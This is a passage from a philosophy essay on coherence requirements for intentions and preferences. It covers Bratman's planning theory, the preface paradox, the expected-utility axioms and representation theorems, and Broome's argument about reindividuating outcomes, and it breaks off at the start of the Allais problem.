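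Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, argues that people often create reasons by forming intentions. Someone may have good reasons to learn the piano and good reasons to study philosophy, with neither choice better than the other. If they pick the piano, they then have a reason to practise every day, which would make no sense without the larger project. Cullity can explain much of this differently. If you could equally well holiday in Melbourne or Tasmania but should not do both, then once you decide on Tasmania you no longer have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, or to accept a free map of it. The decision removes the force of your reason to go to Melbourne without adding a reason to go to Tasmania. Decisions can also change the facts. A shopper who has picked the wrong toothpaste may have most reason to buy it once they are in the queue, because going back is not worth the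 trouble. Cullity accepts that a group's fair decision can be a reason for its members to carry it out, but the requirements of fairness help to explain why.

On Broome's view, if you intend to do something, you must do it unless you repudiate the intention. In Verbeek's example, someone decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. They have violated this requirement if they never changed their mind and nothing stopped them, but not if they deliberately dropped the plan, even for no reason. The requirement is strict because no opposing reason excuses someone who keeps the intention and doesn't act on it, but it does not imply that the phone call is worth making.

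Bratman wants more stability than this. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of his later essays, he thinks a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Someone who every few hours gave up the plan to take the Sunday flight and then readopted it would comply with Broome's requirement, but a spouse would find it hard to plan to meet them at the airport.

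### The preface paradox

Joint achievability depends on the agent's beliefs, so it matters whether those beliefs must always be consistent with one another. In Makinson's preface paradox (1965), inconsistency seems sensible. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also writes in the preface that the book doubtless contains a mistake. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she may well realise this.

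Suppose the book contains 300 claims, she is 99 per cent confident of each, and mistakes in different claims are independent. Her credence that all the claims are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should be about 95 per cent confident that there is a mistake. These credences obey the rules of probability. The inconsistency arises only when we describe her as simply believing each claim and also believing that at least one of them is false.

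The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses. John MacFarlane treats the case as a conflict between substantive and structural rationality, because the beliefs that the author's evidence supports are not coherent. Worsnip argues that the author is not even structurally irrational. If Worsnip is right, not every large set of beliefs is required to be consistent, though Linda's contradictory beliefs about her job still violate a requirement.

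Inconsistent beliefs also cause a problem for Bratman's definition of strong consistency. If the author's beliefs cannot all be true, she cannot carry out any plan while they are all true, so even her intention to have lunch fails the test. Bratman avoids the problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs are consistent, but then his definition doesn't cover the author and probably most other people. A usable test would presumably include only the beliefs relevant to the plan.

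The paradox also arises for intentions. A tourist might intend to see each of twenty sights while expecting, from experience, to miss at least one. It isn't obvious that she should cross one off her list. Bratman may be able to excuse her by appealing to the phrase "other things being equal". But he has reason to be stricter about intentions than about confident beliefs. He holds that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend both, because intentions must be able to combine into a larger plan. High confidence does not combine in this way, as the author's 300 claims show.

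### Two video games

In Bratman's hardest case, a man aims at two goals while knowing that he cannot reach both. He is ambidextrous and plays two difficult video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both.

Playing both games is a sensible strategy. Suppose that he has a one in five chance of getting each missile on course, and that success in one game does not affect success in the other. If he plays one game, his chance of the reward is 20 per cent. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, which has a probability of

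2 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 32 per cent

But if he intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, he violates joint achievability. Bratman concludes that the man does not intend to hit either target, though one could instead conclude that joint achievability is not a requirement of rationality. On Bratman's view, the man is *trying* to hit each target, and perhaps he intends to try. If he then hits target 1 through his own skill, he has hit it intentionally, so a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing.

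Bratman considers the objection that the requirement doesn't apply here because having both intentions would benefit the man. He replies that the man gets the improved odds just by trying to hit each target, so he gains nothing by also intending to hit them. Bratman also considers the suggestion that only intentions for the future need to be consistent. He replies that the man may have planned his games that morning, and they remain part of his plan for the day while he is playing. Nor do we excuse inconsistent beliefs just because they are about the present.

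This reply makes "intend" narrower than it often is in ordinary speech, where we might say that the man intends to hit target 1. Cullity describes the case without relying on that word. Someone can plan *towards* a goal, by doing what promotes it, without planning *from* it, which means relying on its success when making other plans. The man plans towards hitting each target, but he would be foolish to plan from hitting either, for example by spending the reward in advance. Planning towards two incompatible goals can be a good hedge. Planning from both would mean relying on something he knows cannot happen, so joint achievability is much more plausible as a requirement on the goals we plan from than on those we plan towards.

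### Cognitivism about intention

The requirements on intentions closely resemble requirements on beliefs. Cognitivists, including Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, argue that the requirements on beliefs explain the ones on intentions. Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* sets out how the explanation might go, using the "Strong Belief Thesis" that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If so, anyone with contradictory intentions also has contradictory beliefs. Similarly, a person who intends to be in New York this afternoon, intends to be in San Francisco this afternoon, and believes that going to one rules out going to the other has three beliefs that cannot all be true.

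Means-end coherence takes a longer argument. Suppose you intend to travel to New York and believe that you will get there only if you intend to buy a ticket. By the Strong Belief Thesis, you believe the first of these propositions as well as the second:

1. I will travel to New York.
2. I will travel to New York only if I intend to buy a ticket.
3. I intend to buy a ticket.

Since (3) follows from (1) and (2), and rationality requires you to believe what follows from your beliefs in this way, you must either believe (3) or give up (1) or (2). But you could believe (3) and be wrong about your own intentions, so this does not quite establish that you must intend to buy a ticket. Cognitivists need a further argument that such a mistake is irrational.

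The way people talk gives the Strong Belief Thesis some support, since "I am going to the concert, but I don't believe that I will" sounds absurd. But the thesis seems false of Bratman's forgetful cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will, and of a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he can. Harman suggests that people like this intend only to *try*.

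I think Brunero's answer to Harman is decisive against this form of cognitivism. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, and he does not intend to bend them. He is means-end incoherent. But he knows that he can try to lift the log with straight legs, since he tried that last time and failed. If he intends only to try, he is not neglecting any means he thinks necessary, so the cognitivist's description of him leaves out the incoherence that the theory was supposed to explain. Velleman suggests that the man has the goal of lifting the log but does not plan on lifting it. This leads to the same problem, because people have to take the necessary means to their goals too.

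Some cognitivists rely on a weaker link between intention and belief. Jay Wallace, for example, proposes that intending something involves believing it is possible. Brunero thinks such a theory might show that means-end incoherence always comes with some incoherence in belief. But he doubts that the faulty beliefs explain what is wrong with the intentions, partly because the theory seems unable to explain closely related practical requirements. Enkrasia is another difficulty for reducing all practical coherence to coherence in belief. An employee can believe she ought to report a fault, and not intend to report it, without having any conflicting beliefs.

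### Plans and expected utility

When Bratman chooses between the cab and the bus, he weighs speed and convenience against cost, which he could do by comparing expected utilities. But he does not consider the limo, because taking it conflicts with his plan to meet his friend. His earlier decisions created the problem of getting to the airport and limited the solutions he compares. Standard expected utility theory starts from a set of options and ranks them, and it does not represent the state of having already settled on something.

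Suppose that meeting the friend and then taking the cab has a utility of 8, and taking the bus instead has a utility of 7. On Sunday morning Bratman hears that a museum near the airport is opening for one day. Skipping the friend, taking the limo and seeing the museum would have a utility of 9. If he compared all three options from scratch, he would choose the museum. But then he would have to rethink everything he had arranged around the meeting. If that effort lowers his utility by 2, he does better to stick to his plan without reconsidering it.

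A defender of expected utility could include the time and effort of deliberation in the calculation. But Bratman would then have to deliberate to find out whether deliberating was worthwhile. He thinks that people mostly rely on habits instead, which lead them to reconsider in response to some kinds of news and not others. Such a habit is reasonable if it serves the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. It can then be reasonable not to reconsider even when reconsidering would have been worthwhile, as it would if the museum option had a utility of 12. Bratman applies this standard only where people don't stop to deliberate about whether to reconsider. He conjectures that AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources might do better to apply it without that restriction.

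Plans also matter when options tie. If the cab and the bus had the same expected utility, the theory would permit either, even after Bratman had chosen one. He could walk back and forth between the taxi rank and the bus stop until he missed his flight, and he would violate the theory only once the delay made one of the options worse. If he had formed an intention to take the cab, he could just get into it.

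Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, argues that decision theory does not explain ordinary reasoning about means. Decision theory relies on a general account of how good outcomes are, but a person can reason correctly about the best means to an end that is not worth pursuing. Bratman still ties plans to desires, since he justifies the practice of planning as a whole by how well it satisfies them. But two hotel guests with the same credences and utilities could reasonably leave for the airport in different ways if one of them, but not the other, had already decided to meet a friend.

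## Preference axioms and utility as requirements on a mind

Few travellers could say how much utility a cab or a bus has for them, but most could say which they prefer. Decision theorists therefore usually start from preferences. They propose conditions, called axioms, on how an agent's preferences fit together. They then prove a representation theorem, which shows that we can describe anyone who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility. If the axioms are coherence requirements, it follows that we can describe anyone with coherent preferences this way.

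### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from 1944, concerns lotteries, which lead to outcomes with given probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, and the prize in a lottery can be another lottery. Let {pA, (1−p)B} be the lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise gives B. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent, and A ≿ B means that one or the other is true. For any lotteries A, B and C:

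- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≿ {pB, (1−p)C}, for every p above 0.

To see the appeal of independence, suppose you choose between A and B, and a coin toss then gives you your choice on heads and C on tails. You get C on tails either way, so it seems that C should not affect your choice.

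Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a slight gain. Many people think that no chance of dying is worth taking for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This suggests that people follow something like continuity in practice, but not that refusing to take the risk would be incoherent.

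The cautious traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but ranks every ticket by the worst city it could lead to. These preferences violate two of the axioms. Continuity fails because any chance of Amsterdam makes a ticket as bad as Amsterdam, so no mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. Independence fails because the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok but is indifferent between an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam and an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam.

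The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a utility u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

Here EU(L) is the expected utility of L, the sum of p × u over its possible outcomes. The proof assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of these lotteries, and that when one lottery is the prize in another, the agent cares only about the overall chance of each outcome.

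The utilities are unique except for their scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure temperature with different zeros and units. We therefore can't say that one outcome is twice as good as another, though we can say that one *difference* in utility is twice as large as another. We also can't use utilities to compare people. Two travellers might have exactly the same preferences, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

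### One violation and several ways to mend it

Nadia hopes to go to a concert. She prefers a front-row seat (A) to a seat at the back (B), and a seat at the back to no seat (C). She is indifferent between a back seat for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the front row and a 30 per cent chance of no seat. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the back seat has a utility of 0.7, for the same reason that the trip to Bangkok had a utility of 3/4.

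On this scale, the utility of any option is the chance of a front-row seat that Nadia finds as good as that option. This explains why the theorem involves averages. If a ticket gives an even chance of the front row or the back, then by independence we can replace the back seat with the 70 per cent lottery without making the ticket better or worse for her. Her overall chance of the front row is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which is also the ticket's expected utility.

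An even chance of the front row or no seat has an expected utility of only 0.5, so Nadia must prefer the back seat. Suppose she prefers the even chance instead. We can show the mistake without mentioning utility. The 70 per cent lottery and the even chance both include a 50 per cent chance of the front row and a 30 per cent chance of no seat. The remaining 20 per cent goes to the front row in the 70 per cent lottery and to no seat in the even chance. Since she prefers the front row to no seat, independence commits her to preferring the 70 per cent lottery. But she prefers the even chance to the back seat, and finds the back seat exactly as good as the 70 per cent lottery, so her preferences form a cycle.

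If the axioms are requirements of rationality, they therefore forbid a combination. With R(...) again meaning that rationality requires what is in the brackets:

R(not [A ≻ C and B ~ {0.7A, 0.3C} and {0.5A, 0.5C} ≻ B])

Nadia could comply by coming to prefer the back seat to the even chance. She could also decide that she had overrated the back seat, and that it is only as good as a 40 per cent chance of the front row. Its utility would then be 0.4, and she would be right to prefer the even chance. Or she might realise that she can't stand the band and would rather have no seat at all. The axioms favour none of these changes. As with Ava, who believes that she ought to extinguish human life, we cannot detach a requirement to have one particular attitude. A friend who knows that the back of the hall has terrible acoustics might advise Nadia well on which preference to revise, but the advice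 would concern her reasons, not her coherence.

Completeness has a different form, because an agent violates it by lacking a preference rather than by combining preferences badly. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires it. Even so, it requires only that Nadia prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them, without specifying which attitude she must have.

### Deriving credences as well

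Buchak's *Decision Theory* (2016) gives Leonard Savage's example of a cook who has to decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten. Savage's 1954 theorem covers such choices by replacing lotteries, whose chances are known, with acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Breaking the egg gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's six axioms, they determine a unique probability function P over the states and a utility function u with an arbitrary scale and zero. The agent prefers acts with higher expected utility, which is the sum of P(s) × u(outcome in s) over all states s.

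We can infer people's credences from their preferences because people would rather have a prize depend on a more likely event. If Nadia would rather win a prize if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads, her credence in rain is above 1/2. If she would rather bet on getting at least one head in two tosses than on rain, her credence in rain is below 3/4. Comparing rain with bets on more tosses narrows the range further.

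Some of Savage's axioms make this method reliable:

- P1: preferences are complete and transitive.
- P2, the "sure-thing principle": states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the preference between them.
- P3: the ranking of outcomes does not depend on which state they occur in.
- P4: which of two events an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.
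- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the states finely enough that changing the outcome in any one part never reverses the preference.

P2 serves much the same purpose as independence. The last two axioms are included mainly because the proof requires them. Someone indifferent between everything would violate P5, but it is hard to see why that would be incoherent.

Savage also needs the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these assignments make no sense. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so to satisfy P3 we have to describe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". But then some act must yield lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold, and the agent must rank that act against all others. It doesn't seem irrational to have no view about how it ranks.

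Richard Jeffrey's theory (1965), with axioms from the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoids these impossible acts. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and an agent can prefer that one proposition be true rather than another. If a proposition can be true in several mutually exclusive ways, its desirability is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is given that the proposition is true. The most distinctive axiom, Averaging, implies that "I get a front seat or a back seat" cannot be better than both possibilities or worse than both. Another axiom is less intuitive, and Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it".

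Jeffrey's preferences do not determine a unique set of credences. Suppose Ann thinks that a dry day and a wet day are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Ben has a credence of 0.75 in a dry day, and gives the two desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. The average is 0 for both of them:

Ann: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0
Ben: 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0

We could divide dry and wet days further by the results of coin tosses, and Ann and Ben would still rank all the resulting propositions in the same order, as long as his credence in each kind of dry day is one and a half times hers and his credence in each kind of wet day is half hers. Their preferences among these propositions don't show which person thinks rain is less likely than not. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this result is correct, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be expected to fix a person's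 beliefs. He adds separate axioms for judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, which makes coherence in belief a further requirement instead of a by-product of coherent preferences.

### Strength of desire or mere description

In a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, Thoma imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, a year on an unseaworthy one has a utility of 20, and staying at home has a utility of 100. The boat's expected utility is therefore 110. Suppose Sam faces this choice and prefers to stay at home. Whether Sam has violated a requirement depends on what the utilities represent.

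Realists think utility is psychologically real, and they usually identify it with the strength of a person's desires. If Sam desires the three outcomes with strengths 200, 20 and 100, Sam has failed to maximise expected utility. Constructivists think utilities are only a convenient description of coherent preferences, so nothing beyond Sam's preferences could make the seaworthy boat's utility 200 for Sam. If all Sam's preferences satisfy the axioms, Sam already maximises expected utility under some other set of utilities that fits them. If they don't, Sam has no utility function to maximise.

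So constructivists cannot understand "maximise expected utility" as a further instruction to someone whose preferences are already coherent. They usually take it to mean that one's preferences should satisfy the axioms. Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction in terms of scope:

Narrow scope: given your utility function, maximise its expectation.
Wide scope: be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise.

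Only the wide-scope reading is equivalent to satisfying the axioms. The narrow-scope reading is closer to how decision theory began. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal valued gambles by their average payout in money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of a person's wealth. Both set the value of each outcome before considering the gambler's preferences.

The narrow reading allows detachment again. If the strengths of Nadia's desires really are 1, 0.7 and 0, she is required to prefer the back seat to the even chance. Realists could reject this reading and instead forbid the combination of those desires with a preference for the even chance, so that Nadia could comply by changing either. If Hume was right that reason cannot change our desires, she can reason her way into compliance only by changing her preference. If she can also reconsider how much she wants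 to sit in the front row, she has several ways to comply.

The realist also requires more than satisfying the axioms. Suppose Nadia wants the back seat to degree 0.7 but, in all her choices between lotteries, treats it as worth 0.4. Her preferences could still satisfy every axiom, because they maximise the expectation of some utility function, though not the one that represents her desires. A constructivist can find nothing wrong with her, whereas a realist would say that her preferences don't fit her desires.

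The realist therefore needs to explain why preferences should follow the average strength of desire, and arguments for the axioms cannot do this alone. Thoma reports Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility captures everything Sam cares about, Sam should be guided by the best estimate of each option's utility. A mathematical result by Bruno de Finetti supports using the expected value as that estimate. Someone who accepts this result could still doubt that only the estimate matters. Sam may also care how bad the worst case is, and the estimate for the boat would still be 110 if the two possible outcomes were 111 and 109.

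Buchak compares the axioms to the laws of logic, since we can check whether preferences satisfy them without asking whether the preferences are reasonable. She thinks consistent preferences involve three things: consistent desires, consistent beliefs, and a consistent way of connecting the two to preferences over acts. An agent can have consistent desires and beliefs without maximising expected utility, because weaker sets of axioms are enough to give the agent a utility function and a probability function. Sam, for example, might have consistent beliefs and desires and yet give extra weight to the worst case. Anyone who calls Sam incoherent has to argue that giving this extra weight is itself a failure of fit between Sam's mental states.

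### Choosing and desiring

The meaning of "preference" also affects whether the axioms apply to a mind or only to behaviour. A preference for A over B can be a disposition to choose A when both are available (a "broad" preference) or a stronger desire for A than for B (an "ordinary" preference). Someone who has resolved to get up at six may be disposed to get up even though they want to stay in bed more. They then have a broad preference for getting up and an ordinary preference for staying in bed.

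Completeness is easier to satisfy with broad preferences. Anyone who has to take one of two options will take one, and we can count that as a preference. But a person may want neither option more and yet not want them equally. It is less obvious, however, that a pattern of dispositions can be irrational. Three habits could lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without ever comparing the options. This may be unfortunate, but it resembles the traveller's irrationality only if the habits reflect what the person thinks or wants.

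Richard Bradley holds that consistency conditions can apply to mental states and judgements, but not to choices. He understands a preference as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, all things considered, as Thoma explains in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (2019). Like Broome, Bradley accepts that rationality depends only on a person's state of mind, and he thinks that when people must decide, they have only the judgements they have made to go on. Thoma grants the claim about rationality for the sake of argument but denies that it supports the claim about judgements, because other attitudes, such as desires a person has not yet taken into account, can also rationally constrain choice. She therefore proposes that preferences track how desirable the options are in light of all the person's relevant attitudes, whether or not the person has made that judgement.

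Bradley's account also makes realism about utility harder to defend. Nadia could consistently judge which of any two lotteries is better without ever judging *how much* better. The theorem would still give her numerical utilities, but if judgements have to be conscious, those utilities would not correspond to any judgement she had made. They might be just a convenient summary of her comparisons.

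### Being representable and being a maximiser

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that representation theorems show much less about an agent's mind than decision theorists have often supposed. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but exchanged his credences and desires for Moriarty's, the theorems would still assign him the same probabilities and utilities.

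An agent with incoherent credences could still satisfy the preference axioms. Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, and maximises expected utility. Her cousin's credences are the squares of hers, 0.49 and 0.09, which are incoherent because they add up to 0.58 instead of 1. But when choosing between bets, the cousin weighs each prize by the square root of the credence in the outcome that yields it. If a bet pays a front-row seat if it rains and otherwise nothing, the cousin weighs the seat by √0.49 = 0.7, as Nadia does. With a suitable rule for bets with more than two outcomes, all their preferences agree. The cousin then satisfies every axiom that Nadia does, and Savage's theorem assigns both of them a credence of 0.7 in rain.

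Some decision theorists have tried to *define* credence and utility as whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the definition would not apply to most people, whose preferences violate the axioms. Many shoppers, for example, will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. A defender could insist that these shoppers enjoy getting a proportionally large discount. But if we adjust people's utilities to fit whatever they do, utility no longer measures what they want, and there is little point in telling them to maximise it.

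The second half of the objection concerns what people *should* be like. If our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it seems to follow only that we ought to be representable as maximisers of expected utility. In another of their examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink a glass of aged whisky, but pours it down the sink. If we could represent this as the behaviour of a puritanical maximiser, the axioms would give us no reason to criticise Jones.

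One could close the gap by assuming that the credences and utilities the theorem assigns to a person are the ones the person really has. David Christensen calls this assumption Representation Accuracy. If it is a claim about psychology, the cousin shows how it could be false, and there is no evidence that people with fully coherent preferences would be like Nadia rather than the cousin. If it is true by definition, then everyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, and the instruction to do so is empty. Meacham and Weisberg also suspect a logical mistake in the argument. Even if I will drive faster when I wear a seat belt, and I ought to wear one, it doesn't follow that I ought to drive faster.

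Christensen accepts that Representation Accuracy is not true of everyone and replaces it with the norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer to stake a prize on the first. This would rule out many mismatches between credence and preference. But the cousin satisfies the norm, since squaring Nadia's credences leaves them in the same order. The norm therefore does not show that the cousin's credences ought to add up to 1.

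Lyle Zynda responds by denying that Nadia and her cousin really differ. If only the order in which they rank events is real in their credences, 0.7 and 0.49 are two ways of writing the same state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You could decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would have to think harder about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain why the second choice is harder, but on Zynda's view there is only an order.

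Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, offers realists a more discriminating answer. We usually measure length so that the lengths of a rod's parts add up to the length of the whole, but we could use a scale on which we multiply them instead. The laws of physics would then look different but describe the same facts. We can change the scale for credences too. Suppose we write 9p + 1 wherever we would have written p. Nadia's credences become 7.3 and 3.7, which violate the rules of probability. If we also subtract 1 from each credence before multiplying by utility, her bet on rain is worth 6.3 × 1 + 2.7 × 0 = 6.3. Every bet, including this one, is now worth nine times its old value, so her preferences are unchanged. Elliott concludes that only the notation has changed. The sizes of gaps in confidence remain meaningful as long as we keep track of the notation.

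Elliott does not extend this to the cousin, who has lower credences than Nadia but a different attitude to risk that compensates for them. There is also a rival whose credences obey the rules of probability. Suppose a neighbour thinks rain is exactly as likely as not, but would enjoy every seat 1.4 times as much as Nadia on a wet day and 0.6 times as much on a dry one. The front-row bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 to the neighbour, and the same bet on no rain is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Nadia assigns the bets the same values. So we could not tell from someone's preferences over these bets, even if they were perfectly coherent, whether that person has Nadia's beliefs or the neighbour's.

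Thoma suggests that realists should argue separately that credences ought to obey the rules of probability and that people ought to maximise the expected satisfaction of their desires. If those arguments succeed, we have some reason to expect that a rational person's real credences and desires match the ones the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg also recommend defending these norms on their own merits, but the theorem would then no longer be the foundation of decision theory.

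Constructivists can give up the claim about people's minds and say only that we ought to prefer *as if* we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this repeats the assumption that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. They are right, if the theorem is meant to prove a norm. But a constructivist who sees decision theory as an account of coherent preferences may accept their point, because on that view the axioms were already the requirement. The case for expected utility then depends on whether coherence requires each axiom, and many people violate the independence axiom without seeming irrational.

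## Which options count as the same, and whether independence is a matter of coherence

Philosophers doubt transitivity less than most of the other axioms, but even a cycle of preferences can look reasonable. In an example of Broome's, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for home, though cultured to turn them down for Rome.

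The traveller with cyclic preferences among cities has the same pattern. Maurice can reply that he is really thinking about four options. Staying at home after turning down Rome ("plain home") is pleasant, whereas staying at home after turning down mountaineering ("cowardly home") is shameful. His preferences among these four options contain no cycle:

plain home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ cowardly home

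### Broome's argument

Anyone with cyclic preferences could give the same reply. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different options, his preferences are no longer cyclic.

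Broome used this problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) to attack moderate Humeans, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself but that some combinations are. Extreme Humeans think that rationality permits any combination. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the argument in seven steps, roughly as follows:

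1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, although they form a cycle among home, Rome and mountaineering.
3. We can explain this by counting plain home and cowardly home as different options.
4. But if any difference can make two options distinct, we can remove every cycle in this way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To give transitivity content, rationality must limit which differences matter. Either two options count as one unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them, or they count as two but rationality requires indifference between them.
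6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either limit.
7. So a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Suppose the difference between plain home and cowardly home does not justify a preference. If they count as one option, Maurice's cycle returns. If they count as two, he ought to be indifferent between them, but his other preferences and transitivity commit him to preferring plain home. He is irrational in both cases. A moderate Humean can't say this, because it makes a particular preference, for plain home over cowardly home, irrational whatever else Maurice prefers.

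Broome thinks a difference justifies a preference when it affects how good the outcome is. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice is rational. This standard is hard to apply, as Filipović shows with a variant of the case in which Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant way. If it does, Broome needs to explain why Herb's hatred of choosing Fiat over Volkswagen does not.

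The argument also qualifies the idea that incoherence is formal. We can't tell that the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A is incoherent unless we know that A stands for the same option both times.

### Letting the agent's concerns decide

Mamou rejects the sixth step. Decision theorists assume that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for example, they assume the agent cares about the money and not about how pretty the colours are. Maurice's preferences are irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are a complete list of what matters to him, but they are fine if cowardice matters to him as well, because the list of four is then the right one. He can't claim that both lists are complete. But Mamou thinks that decision theory does not determine which list is complete, so a moderate Humean can leave that question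 to a separate theory of how to represent choices.

Mamou applies the same point to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. But most also preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. Decision theorists usually call this inconsistent because the two pairs of programmes have the same effects. They assume that people care only about how many live and die, and see no difference between "being saved" and "not dying".

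Filipović replies that Herb's list is complete too, since Herb cares a great deal about which shares he is turning down. If what matters under the separate theory depends on Herb's own view, his cycle won't count as irrational. If it doesn't, his preferences are irrational because they conflict with the theory, not because they are inconsistent.

James Dreier suggested a way for Humeans to keep some content in transitivity. Maurice can never choose between plain home and mountaineering, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would be cowardly. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice, and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Since he prefers plain home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer plain home to mountaineering. He is irrational if he doesn't, or if he doesn't care about turning down the mountains and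 had never noticed the cycle.

Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems rational, yet she does not prefer plain home to mountaineering. Dreier could answer that in her case we should divide Rome, not home, into two options. Mamou thinks it implausible that people must compare so many options they could never choose between. But Dreier's test doesn't require people to make all these comparisons in advance, just as people can have consistent beliefs without checking them all.

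Herb is a harder case for Dreier, because he might well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen and so pass the test. Filipović concludes that any limit based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive, while any other limit needs a further theory of what is worth caring about. Filipović suggests keeping the simple descriptions and accepting that transitivity is not a requirement in every domain. It might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. However, we would still have to say which domains it applies to, and it is hard to see how to do that without deciding which of an agent's concerns are legitimate.

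A moderate Humean has a better answer to Herb, because moderate Humeans also think that preferences about means should fit preferences about ends. Herb wants only the highest return, and the return on Fiat shares does not depend on what he turned down to buy them. Unless he believes it does, his preferences conflict with his aim. In another version of the case, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This belief is silly, but a Humean can say that Herb's mistake is in how he responds to the evidence, not in how his attitudes fit together.

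So Broome's argument does not show that moderate Humeans must become extreme ones. If options count as different when the agent cares about the difference, transitivity still rules out the preferences of a traveller who cares only about the cities. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, also find this principle the most defensible that philosophers have proposed, although they point out that it can be hard to apply. Suppose a guest at tea takes the middle-sized slice of cake when there are three, but the smallest when the largest is gone. We can ask whether the guest is being polite, but it is much less useful to ask someone facing a complicated gamble whether they regard two ways of winning nothing as different outcomes.

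### The Allais problem

The French economist Allais published the best-known objection to independence in 1953. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and someone draws one at random. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
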